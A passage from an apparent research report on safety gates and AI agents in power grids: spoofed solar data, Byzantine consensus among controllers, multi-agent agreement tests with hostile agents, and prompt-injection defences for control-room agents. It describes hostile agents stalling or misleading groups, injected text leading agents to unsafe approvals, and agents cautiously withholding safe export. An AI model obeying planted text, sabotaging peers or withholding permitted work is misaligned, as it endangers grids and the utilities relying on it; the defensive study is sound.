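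A gate that only compared the meter reading with the estimate might have missed this, because the two differ by just 0.6 volts and the meters in the study have a typical error of nearly 0.4 volts. In Xia's tests, such a gate approved 58% of unsafe requests. Recalculating the final voltage from the meter reading works better, because even a small difference matters if it takes the result over the limit.

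The gate also takes a trial step. It allows a quarter or half of the requested increase, reads the meters again and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. This can reveal a mistake in the grid model, but it made almost no difference against false solar data.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests refused with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95% | 3% |
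| Conventional with 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional with 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Same channel read again, compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, final voltage recalculated, plus trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The new gate approved none of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. Its main drawback was that it refused 22% of safe requests, mostly because of ordinary meter error. If a safe request would take the voltage to 125.7 and the meter reads 0.4 too high, the gate calculates 126.1 and refuses. Without the trial step, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that ended between 0.75% and 1% below it. A utility could therefore use the extra check only for requests that the twin predicts will end near the limit.

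Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests the gate approved from 19% to 0.2%. It also raised the share of safe requests the gate refused from 11% to 37%, because each additional meter is another chance for an error to push the result over the limit. Accurate meters would help with both problems.

In Xia's test, feeding the four readings into the state estimator blocked fewer unsafe requests than recalculating the voltage directly from the meters. Xia tuned both methods to refuse a similar share of safe requests. The gate that recalculated the voltage approved 8.4% of unsafe requests, while the one that used the improved estimate approved 31.9%. The estimator weighed the four true readings against many false ones, so they typically corrected only about a sixth of the error at the metered points.

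When Xia set the estimator to give much less weight to all data from the vendor cloud, it did nearly as well as the direct check, approving 10.4% of unsafe requests. It did better than the direct check when only one aggregator's reports were false. But someone had to decide in advance which data to distrust. The direct check is also easier to audit, since it is one addition and one comparison per meter.

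### Attacks fitted to the gate, and mistakes in the records

The 3.1% figure comes from attacks designed to fool the conventional gate. Xia also tested attacks adapted to the new gate, and these exposed a mistake in its design. The voltage readings were independent, but the twin still relied partly on the solar systems' own reports to predict the rise. The adapted attacks got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia changed the twin to calculate the rise from the operator's own commands, and that share fell to 20%.

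The increase from 3.1% to 20% overstates the effect of adapting the attack, because Xia ran this test on a fresh set of requests. On that set, the repaired gate approved 11% of unsafe requests even under attacks designed for the conventional gate. Most of the additional approvals were for small violations. Among requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%, the adapted attacks got 1.7% through. Against a gate that fed readings from the same meters into the state estimator, attacks adapted to that gate got 78% of all unsafe requests through.

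Even so, the worst case could be worse than 20%, because Xia's simulated attacker chose from a fixed set of methods and a real attacker might find others. The study also assumes that the attacker can't alter the electricity meters, which is why it can treat them as independent. The results don't show whether the gate would still work if an attacker could change those readings too.

Errors in the utility's records also led the gates to approve unsafe requests, without any attacker. When the records listed a solar system on the wrong phase, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new gate 12%. Customers' meters help less here because the utility uses the same records to determine which phase each meter is on. The trial step helped in these cases, but it was often too small for its effect to stand out from measurement noise. When the records gave the wrong electrical resistance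 for a line, the conventional gate approved 24% of unsafe requests and the new gate 10%.

Whether a source is independent therefore depends on what has gone wrong. The solar systems' own voltage reports are nearly as useful a second check as the customers' meters if the only mistake is in the utility's records, but they are useless if someone controls the vendor cloud.

### What did the Claude models do?

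On 4 November 2026, Xia gave the approval task to three Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each could run state estimation, consult the twin, read up to twelve meters and make one trial step. It could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or pass it to a person. Every tool labelled its results with their source.

Contrary to Xia's expectation, the agents did not fail like the conventional gate. They read independent meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being instructed to verify anything. They found that voltages near the solar systems were higher than the estimate, and they reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. In 174 trials with unsafe requests and false data, none of their decisions caused a violation, while a simple script that relied on the estimate caused one every time.

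The 174 trials are weaker evidence than 174 separate requests would be, because they consist of 29 requests, each run with two versions of the false data on three models. The tools may also have made the check more likely by offering an independent source and labelling it as one. An agent without access to such meters could not have made the comparison.

A misleading note in the request data led to three unsafe approvals under false data. Haiku approved two requests without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading the twelve meters it was allowed, all at the solar systems rather than where the twin predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus made no such mistake. Wrong phase records led to a few more violations, as shown in the next table, which covers trials without the note.

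| Who decides | Violations under false data | Violations with wrong phase records | Share of safe export released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 58 of 58 | 13 of 23 | 100% |
| The same script with Xia's gate | 3 of 58 | 2 of 23 | 96% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 4 of 23 | 73% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 1 of 23 | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 23 | 68% |

The last column shows how much the agents' caution reduced safe exports. When the data were correct and the requests safe, the agents released only 68% to 76% of the export requested, mostly because they approved requests only in part. A simple script combined with the gate released 96%, with only a few violations. These figures give a utility little reason to use a language model for a decision this narrow. An agent might be more useful for tasks the study doesn't cover, such as explaining a refusal or finding the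 mistake in the records.

Xia also tried putting the gate's rules into the agents' instructions. When phase records were wrong, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These numbers are too small to show a real difference between the models or an overall benefit. A script that followed the written rules exactly still caused violations in 6 of the 23 unsafe cases, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

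Applying the gate to the agents' decisions worked better. Including the trials with the misleading note, the gate let through no unsafe requests in 261 trials with false data and one in 69 trials with wrong phase records. It reduced safe export by at most four percentage points, because the agents were already cautious.

The small models that Zheng and colleagues tested did much worse. After proposing unsafe actions, they received data from an independent source and could revise their proposals, but about 70% of the new proposals were still unsafe. The Claude models' good results therefore don't show that language models in general will use better evidence when they have it.

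### Does it help to make the check compulsory?

The next day, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version of the test, the agent could choose whether to use it. In the other, the simulated grid carried out only actions that the gate had approved. Each model handled 298 cases in each version.

When the safety check was voluntary, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences are small enough to be chance. Nearly all the violations were actions that the checker had approved by mistake, mostly because the phase records were wrong, and requiring agents to use the checker doesn't correct those errors.

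A script that never used the checker caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although it then released no solar power either. A compulsory check protects the utility from an agent that skips it. The utility can't assume that its agent will always behave as Haiku and Sonnet did, because the utility may change the model, the instructions or the tools. In Xia's test, the requirement reduced the safe export released by five percentage points for Haiku and two for Sonnet, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

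### From simulation to a working grid

The evidence on gates for power grids is limited. Rafy and Xia each worked alone and tested their gates only in simulation. Xia used one feeder, steady-state snapshots and one family of language models, and designed the tools the agents used. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues in another field support the general finding that a check needs evidence the attacker can't influence, but the exact percentages depend on how Xia placed the requests, the meters and the attacker.

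Snapshots also leave out the time between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues tested this gap on a real database by having another program change the data after the last check but before the action. All the gates that relied only on earlier checks allowed the same 12 unsafe changes in 36 trials, even when they had used an independent source. A gate that checked every condition within the same database transaction as the change allowed none, because the other program could not alter the data between the check and the change.

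An operator can't lock a feeder in the same way. Reading customers' meters on demand takes minutes, according to Xia, and in that time a cloud may pass or a large load may switch off. The operator can release the export in stages and measure the voltage after each stage. Inverters that regulate themselves can respond faster, but only nine of the 26 solar systems on Xia's feeder adjust their reactive power when the voltage changes. The other 17 are older and lack that function.

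More realistic tests may come from the US government. In April, the U.S. Department of Energy introduced Mjölnir, a platform where utilities and suppliers can upload their AI models and test how well they withstand attacks (*CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). An extension called Stormbreaker followed in July, covering language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. Users can change one part of a system at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

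A utility could use this to test the effect of shared data by falsifying one source, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether its agent and its gate fail together. The department has invited utilities and suppliers to use Stormbreaker, but its announcement contains no test results.

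## What happens when one member of a group of controllers is faulty or hostile?

In consensus control, each device repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours' and acts on the value the group settles on. The group can keep working when any one controller fails, but each member can also influence all the others. A safety gate works best when every command has to pass through it, and consensus control has no single point where such a gate could be placed.

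### How devices agree without a central controller

Engineers have mostly studied consensus control in microgrids, which are small grids that can disconnect from the main grid and supply themselves. *Distributed Resilient Secondary Control for Microgrids with Attention-based Weights* (Li and Wang, 2024) describes three levels of control. At the first, each inverter responds to the local frequency on its own. At the second, the devices use consensus to correct the remaining frequency error and share the load in proportion to their capacity. At the third, a central program works out the cheapest schedule and sends reference values. In the paper's simulation, the devices update their second-level values every hundredth of a second. A language model is far too slow for that, but it could set the references at the third level or negotiate with other agents over slower decisions, such as which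 batteries charge overnight.

The second and third levels can work against each other. Suppose the schedule has a battery charging at 20 kilowatts because power is cheap, and demand suddenly rises. A conventional sharing rule may make the battery discharge. *Resilient Hierarchical Power Control for Hybrid GFL/GFM Microgrids Under Mixed Cyber-Attacks* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the devices instead agree on one percentage, and each departs from its schedule by that much. If they settle on 10%, a generator scheduled for 50 kilowatts adds 5, and the battery charges at 18 kilowatts instead of 20.

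Consensus can also divide up an order for power. Khatana, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Malicious Agent Detection Scheme for Resilient Power Apportioning in Microgrids*, use a method in which only some devices receive the order. Say three batteries can supply 5, 5 and 10 kilowatts, and the first receives an order for 12. Each battery holds two numbers, its part of the order and its capacity:

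- order: 12, 0, 0
- capacity: 5, 5, 10

The batteries keep averaging both numbers with their neighbours until each battery holds 4 and 6.67. Each then divides 4 by 6.67, gets 0.6, and supplies 60% of its capacity. The three batteries supply 3, 3 and 6 kilowatts, or 12 in total, and none of them needs a list of the others' capacities.

### One stuck inverter

Now take five inverters that share a load by agreeing on a percentage of their capacity. Four of them hold 48, 50, 50 and 52. The fifth has a fault and always sends 100. If each of the four averages all five values, they all move to 60, because the five add up to 300. In the next round they average four 60s and a 100, which gives 68, and then 74.4. After *k* rounds the four are at

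100 − 50 × 0.8ᵏ

so after ten rounds they have reached almost 95. No attacker is necessary, since a frozen sensor or a software error would have the same effect. As LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) note in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, a single member can bring a whole group to any value simply by holding its own constant.

A simple remedy is for each device to discard the highest and the lowest value before it averages.

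| Round | Mean of the four, plain averaging | Mean of the four, extremes discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 68 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 50.7 |

The filter keeps the four between 48 and 52 whatever the fifth inverter sends. In general, if at most F members are faulty, each device discards the F highest and F lowest values. A faulty value remains only if F others lie above it and F below it. At most F − 1 of those others are faulty, so at least one value on each side comes from a working device. Every remaining value is therefore within the range of the working devices' values.

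LeBlanc and colleagues use a slightly less strict filter, in which a device discards only values more extreme than its own, so it always keeps its own. Their proof covers any network and any behaviour by the faulty members, as long as no device has more than F faulty neighbours.

The filter guarantees a result within a range, but not the exact average. The four inverters end at 50.7, although their own mean was 50. A small error like this may not matter when devices share a load, but the filter would break the method for dividing up an order. The three batteries started with 12, 0 and 0, and a filter would discard the 12, which is the order itself. Shared dispatch therefore needs some other protection.

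### How many faulty members can a group tolerate?

A Byzantine participant may send any value, including different values to different neighbours, through fault or malice. A stuck inverter is a milder fault because it sends everyone the same number. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

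"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) shows that a group of three can't guarantee agreement if one member is faulty or hostile. Suppose a coordinator sends an order to batteries A and B. A receives "discharge", but B tells A that it received "charge". A can't tell whether B is misreporting its order or the coordinator sent two different ones.

Adding a fourth member solves the problem. The coordinator sends its order to A, B and C, which tell each other what they received and follow the majority. If C is faulty, A still has two matching copies of the true order, its own and B's. If the coordinator is faulty and sends three different orders, A, B and C all end up with the same three, so a fixed tie-breaking rule leads them to the same decision.

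In general, N members can tolerate B Byzantine participants only if

N ≥ 3B + 1.

A group of five inverters can tolerate one faulty or hostile member, and a group of 10,000 home batteries can tolerate 3,333. Lamport and colleagues proved that these limits still apply when the members only need to agree on nearly equal values instead of identical ones.

The result depends on every message arriving intact, the receiver knowing who sent it, and members being able to detect a missing message. In the basic version, every member must also be able to message every other member directly. Home batteries on ordinary internet connections won't always meet these conditions.

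Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit, because B can no longer misreport what the coordinator sent. The working members can then agree on the same order however many traitors there are. But if the coordinator is a traitor, they may all agree on a harmful order with a valid signature.

The condition also guarantees only that some method of reaching agreement exists. A particular method, such as discarding extremes, may require more than this condition, especially when each device has only a few neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight devices in two groups of four. Each device is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the opposite group. The network is well connected, since splitting it would require removing five devices.

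Suppose the first group holds 48, the second holds 52, and each device discards as extreme up to two values above its own and up to two below. A device in the first group receives three 48s and two 52s. It discards both 52s and stays at 48. Devices in the second group likewise discard the 48s and stay at 52. The two groups never agree, even though all eight devices work correctly.

To rule this out, LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a measure called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of its devices, at least one group contains a device with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. That device receives enough outside values that some remain after filtering, so it starts to shift its group's values. In the example, each device has only two neighbours in the opposite group and discards both their values.

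A network must be more robust when members may be faulty, because the one device with enough outside neighbours may itself be faulty. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), a network in which each device may have up to *f* Byzantine neighbours is safe if it is (2*f* + 1)-robust, while some 2*f*-robust networks fail. The survey describes this stricter condition as a trade-off for using a rule that each device can follow with little computation and without knowing the whole network.

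Communication links cost money, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives a way to build networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links. This helps when designing a microgrid's communications from scratch. It helps less when customers keep joining and leaving, because each change can lower the robustness and no single device would detect the drop.

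### What tests on microgrids have shown

Khatana and colleagues tested a defence for shared dispatch on actual controllers connected to a simulated grid. They modelled the grid on the University of Minnesota's campus, with eight large buildings that needed power from 50 DERs in the surrounding network. Instead of discarding extreme values, the devices check each other's arithmetic:

1. At the start, each device tells its neighbours how much weight it gives to each value it receives.
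2. In every later round, it sends its new value together with the weighted sum of what it received in the previous round.
3. Each neighbour uses that sum to calculate what the new value should be.
4. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, the neighbour marks the link as compromised and passes an alarm through the network.
5. The remaining devices drop the compromised links and divide up the order again.

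Khatana and colleagues report that the method was effective in the experiment. The check needs only local communication, and it catches accidental calculation errors as well as sabotage. However, their proof assumes that every device starts with truthful information. A battery that overstates its capacity from the beginning could do its later arithmetic correctly and still fail to deliver its share. The aggregator or utility would need a meter to detect this.

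Li and Wang ran a harsher test, but only in simulation. Their microgrid had 17 power sources. After two seconds, three sources shut down and three others began to send false values, as did some of the channels that carried the reference values. Two seconds later, two more sources went bad, bringing the total to eight. Ordinary averaging lost control in both stages. LeBlanc and colleagues' filter kept control in the first stage, when no device had more than two bad neighbours, but failed in the second, when some had three. This fits the theory. The network was 5-robust, which is enough to tolerate two bad neighbours per device, but tolerating three requires a 7-robust network.

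Li and Wang's own method kept working in both stages. Each device records how far each neighbour's values have been from its own, and gives less weight to neighbours whose values have differed greatly in the past. This works even when bad neighbours outnumber good ones, a case that filters that discard extreme values cannot handle.

However, Li and Wang's proof assumes that working devices start within 1% of the correct value and that false values are, on average, at least about 3% off, so it doesn't cover a device that sends smaller errors. The method also failed when they changed one parameter from 0.9 to 0.4. Ding and colleagues criticise existing defences, including filters, for often relying on restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how large the false values can be. Their own scheme adds a prediction of missing messages, and they too tested it in simulation.

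No attack on consensus control in a working grid appears to have been publicly reported. Li and Wang motivate their work with the WannaCry ransomware and blackouts in Brazil, but neither was an attack of this kind. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland targeted substations and the utilities' control systems. One likely reason for the lack of reported attacks is that most DERs still receive commands from a central server, so there are few consensus-controlled grids to attack. The lack of incidents is therefore weak evidence that such a grid would be safe.

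### Can language models agree on a number?

Inverters follow a fixed averaging rule, so engineers can prove what a group of them will do. Language model agents instead generate each message anew. Two studies from 2026 tested whether groups of these agents can reach agreement at all.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones (those trying to agree) held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers.

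Without a hostile agent, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups using Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and those using Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. In most failed runs, the talks stalled and time ran out.

Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions warned that hostile agents might be present, even though none were. An operator who adds such a warning may therefore make the group less reliable when no attacker is present.

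Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even one made success collapse. The hostile agents mostly prevented the group from finishing and rarely led it to a wrong number. They were weaker than true Byzantine participants because they had to send everyone the same message.

These are poor results for an easy task. With no hostile agents, a program that always took the lowest number would succeed every time after one round, so the difficulty comes entirely from leaving the choice to a language model.

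Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, connected this kind of game to the classical theory. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and added hostile agents that tried to keep the group from agreeing. By the formula, 15 honest members can tolerate up to seven hostile ones. The agents often failed to agree with only two hostile agents present, and more rounds didn't reliably help.

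Anand and Pappas then had ordinary software discard the extreme proposals before the honest agents saw them, and success rose to about 100%. In practice nobody knows exactly how many agents are hostile, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter set for six hostile agents when there were fewer. Each figure in the table comes from ten trials.

| Hostile agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter set for six |
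|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row shows that the filter helped even when no agent was faulty or hostile. With 15 agents and six proposals cut from each end, an agent saw at most three numbers from the middle, which were usually close together. The software had already removed most of the disagreement, so the model only had to pick a number nearby.

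The filter worked with more hostile agents than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas attribute this to their simulated attackers pushing towards the ends of the scale, where the filter removes values automatically. The attackers also didn't know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas expect that a more sophisticated attacker could get around it. On a network where agents had many but not all possible links, agreement was common even without the filter, which made little difference.

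### Agents that judge their neighbours' answers

A filter can discard the highest and lowest of seven numbers, but it can't do the same with seven written switching plans, because they have no numerical order. For tasks with written answers, researchers have agents score each other's work.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a scheme in which one set of agents writes answers and another scores them on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. The system combines the scores with a type of median, which limits the influence of a hostile evaluator that gives a bad answer full marks. The scheme requires a majority of the evaluators to be honest. The evaluators included strong models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

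In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have the agents score answers themselves, without separate evaluators. Each agent answers a question, then scores its own answer and those of its neighbours. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The researchers compared this with an earlier method in which agents rely on each other's reported confidence. The hostile agents in the test gave wrong answers and reported full confidence.

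The table shows how often most of the honest agents had the right answer after six rounds. The ranges cover different communication networks.

| Mathematics problems | Honest agents | Hostile agents | Relying on reported confidence | Scoring answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 | 4 GPT-4o mini, 2 GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0% | 77–83% |
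| HMMT-25 | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

An agent's reported confidence is a bad basis for trust, since a hostile agent can report any level of confidence. A hostile battery agent, for example, could label any forecast "99% certain".

Of these agreement tests, only the one in the last row used a model close to the current frontier. Its four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem when working alone, but their accuracy fell to 93% after six rounds of discussion with three hostile agents, so they would have done better to ignore the others. The stronger agents in the AIME test also lost accuracy, from about 76% to 68% on average, while the weaker ones gained. Discussion can be worthwhile when members have different abilities or information, but the weakest members can also make the best ones less accurate.

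Three hostile agents out of seven is more than the classical formula allows, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem guarantees agreement whatever the hostile members do, including sending conflicting messages to different members. Lee and colleagues tested only hostile agents that repeated answers from a weaker model. A strong model can also check a mathematical answer for itself, but no number between 0 and 50 is right or wrong in itself.

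A power-flow calculation can show whether a neighbour's dispatch plan would overload a line, but it is only as reliable as the meter readings behind it. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them, and keep its own wrong answer. They tested groups of only seven and nine agents, without tools or longer conversations.

### From agreeing on a number to dispatching power

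The agents in these experiments did not control any electrical equipment. In the number games, any value was acceptable as long as all the agents agreed on it. Agents controlling a group of batteries have to agree on outputs that add up to the power ordered, stay within each battery's limits and don't overload the local wires. Each owner would also rather keep some charge for the evening, which gives even an honest agent a reason to hold out for a smaller share of the output. The experiments left out such incentives by design.

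Most of the models were also small. Qwen3-14B did better than Qwen3-8B at agreeing on a number, so stronger models would probably do better still. But no published test of the number game appears to use a leading model, and a utility would want a success rate much closer to 100% than to 67%.

Filtering out extreme values has a particular drawback in power grids, where the unusual reading may be the important one. Suppose ten inverters on a feeder compare voltages, and only the one at the far end is above the limit. A filter that discards the highest value removes the only warning. Li and Wang criticise such filters for ignoring suspicious values whether or not the sender is misbehaving. Each device's own limits should therefore override the group's agreement, as they should any remote order, so that the filter affects only how the devices share the work.

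Someone also has to choose how many hostile members the filter should withstand. In Anand and Pappas's test, setting this number too high did no harm, but there every agent could receive messages from every other. In a sparse network, a higher setting requires more links, and without them it can split the group, as in the eight-device example. Setting it too low leaves the group exposed to any hostile members beyond that number. Counting devices as if they failed independently is also risky, because one compromised vendor cloud could turn thousands of batteries hostile at once, and agents may learn to cheat from one another.

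For now, the evidence favours letting ordinary software reach the agreement. A language model agent could turn an owner's wishes into limits, such as "keep half the charge for tomorrow's drive", and a fixed algorithm with a known proof could then divide the order among the batteries. The agent would affect how much its own battery contributes but would take no part in the exchange of values between controllers.

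If agents do negotiate directly, they need a deadline. Berdoz and colleagues' game takes two model calls per round, so at three seconds a call, 50 rounds would use up a five-minute dispatch interval. When time runs out, each device could return to its last approved schedule. Hostile members in these tests mostly stalled the talks, so an attacker might be able to trigger that fallback at will. The grid therefore has to be able to tolerate those schedules even on the worst evening of the year.

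## Can messages and documents mislead an agent that runs infrastructure?

When language model agents negotiate over power, they exchange written reasons as well as numbers. An agent that plans maintenance or dispatch at a utility would read far more text, including shift notes, work orders, alarm descriptions and other agents' reports. Any of these may contain a sentence that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A conventional controller, by contrast, reads numbers in fixed fields. It treats whatever arrives in the voltage field as a voltage, so a false value can make it act wrongly but can't give it a new task.

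El Makroum and colleagues built a home energy agent that infers a car's charging deadline from the titles and times of calendar entries, so text helps control a device. If the agent misreads an entry, the car may be only half charged in the morning. In a control room, an agent could similarly infer from a work order whether a line is free for switching.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

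Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent remedy. A model receives its instructions and the documents as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but nothing in its design enforces a separation between the documents and its own instructions.

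David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises developers to limit the damage it can do. Ordinary software should restrict what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. A useful rule is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that reads a contractor's work order could then request an outage, as the contractor can, but not open a breaker. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

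### What the defences cost

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) groups the defences into three types. Developers can filter incoming text, strengthen the boundary between instructions and data, or enforce limits outside the model.

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that blocks or removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including filters, on 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task required the agent to follow at least one legitimate instruction it found along the way. Two of the filters often couldn't tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones, and the agent's usefulness fell to nearly zero. This is a bad sign for control rooms, where procedures and switching orders consist largely of instructions.

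Developers can strengthen the boundary between instructions and data by marking outside text as data, or by training the model to ignore commands in it. The effect on the model's usefulness depends heavily on the method. In *Heads of Security* (2026), one separation method left a model unable to call tools, and so almost useless, while a training method called SecAlign raised usefulness on two benchmarks.

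A model can complete its task and still lose part of the text. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, planted harmless questions in documents and checked whether the model answered them, handled them as part of the text, or dropped them. They counted a model as secure if it didn't answer the questions and as faithful if it didn't drop them. None of the 48 configurations did well on both measures. The most faithful model scored 96.5% on fidelity but only 47.8% on security. The two most secure configurations both used SecAlign and reached 99.3% on security but only 71% to 74% on fidelity. More reasoning made models more secure but not more faithful.

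For a grid operator, an agent that omits legitimate text could be as dangerous as one that obeys an injected instruction. A work order may state that a line must stay dead while a crew is working on it. Because that sentence looks like an instruction, an agent guarding against injections might leave it out of a summary, even though it is the most important information in the document. Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how much harm each would do in a particular deployment.

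Limits outside the model give the strongest protection, but they suit some jobs better than others. One such defence, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, then controls where those data can go. It stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, an older benchmark in which only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway. It was much less useful on AgentDyn, where every task requires this. *Twin Agent* (2026) also warns that separating the handling of untrusted text from privileged actions can be impractical for some tasks. A fixed plan might work for checking outage requests against a list of rules, but it would not work for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, where each reading determines what the agent should look at next.

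*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that 34 can't support tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it reads. Ten need a person to step in. None protects against attacks that keep an agent busy until it is useless, so a utility would need a fallback for an agent that stalls.

Wang and colleagues also tested several defences on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The strictest one kept the agent from using forbidden tools but cut its usefulness to below 30%, and another took three times as long as the unprotected agent. The defences were much weaker when misleading text changed a value or a conclusion but left the agent using a permitted tool. These defences checked whether the tool was allowed, but not whether the reasoning behind its use was sound. This matters on a grid, where an order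 to discharge batteries may be harmless at 5 megawatts but overload a line at 50. A safety gate that calculates the physical effect can catch such an error if its measurements are accurate.

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the combined evidence as "partial risk reduction, not a general solution". However, recent models are much harder to mislead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested agents that used tools and web browsers. With an automatic check on the agents' actions, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models. Without the check, 0.09% succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03% without one.

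Anthropic commissioned this test, and the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. The attackers had also tuned their texts to an older Claude model, so attacks designed for the newer ones might do better. Results also don't transfer reliably from one kind of task to another. In Xia's export test, a misleading note led two of three recent Claude models to a few unsafe approvals, which a gate outside the agent then blocked. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room run by language models. Hostile messages there led to the loss of a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model.

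### False claims without an attacker

An agent can also mislead the next agent in a chain by mistake. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) studied a chain of three agents that controls batteries and renewable generation on a simulated rural network in 15-minute steps. A forecaster predicts the demand and the available renewable power at each node. An estimator then estimates the voltages from the forecast and some meter readings. Finally, a dispatcher sets the batteries and the curtailment, and states the highest voltage and the total curtailment it expects. Each agent passes on numbers without indicating how uncertain they are.

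Bahi and Masrur call a false claim in such a chain a cyber-physical hallucination. A claimed value counts as one if it differs from the grid's physical state by more than a set tolerance, which is 1% of nominal voltage for a voltage and five percentage points for a battery's charge. An action counts if it breaks a device's limits, causes a voltage violation when a safe action was available, or has a real effect that contradicts the dispatcher's own description. Typical errors include a value in the wrong unit, a battery set to charge instead of discharge, and an old message that an agent repeats as new.

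Bad-data detection looks for wrong measurements. Here the measurements may be correct while an agent's claims about them are wrong, so Bahi and Masrur placed a checking layer between the agents and the equipment:

1. The layer compares the claims with each other and with the meters, using a simplified grid model. For example, the claimed demand minus the claimed generation, plus losses, should match the power measured at the substation.
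2. A small neural network gives each claim a score for how suspicious these differences look.
3. The layer compares this score with the scores of correct claims from earlier days.
4. If it flags a forecast, it substitutes the last value that passed the check. It then runs the estimator again and, if the dispatcher's inputs have changed, asks the dispatcher for a new action.
5. If the new action still looks wrong, the layer replaces it with the closest action that keeps every predicted voltage within the limits, with a margin.

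Step 3 turns the score into a probability. If *n* correct claims are available for comparison and *k* of them scored at least as high as the new one, then

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 correct claims scored at least as high as the claim being tested, p is 5/1,000, meaning a correct claim would look this suspicious only about once in 200 times. The layer flags the claims with the lowest p-values, adjusting for the number of claims it tests at once.

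Bahi and Masrur then let the agents control the simulated network for 16 days and injected about 126 errors per run. The table gives averages over three runs. The conventional test and the digital twin used the same correction steps as GridAnchor.

| Protection | Faulty actions carried out per run | Share of voltages outside the limits | Renewable energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 0.07% | 30.1 MWh |
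| Conventional bad-data test | 0 | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh |
| Digital twin | 0 | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh |
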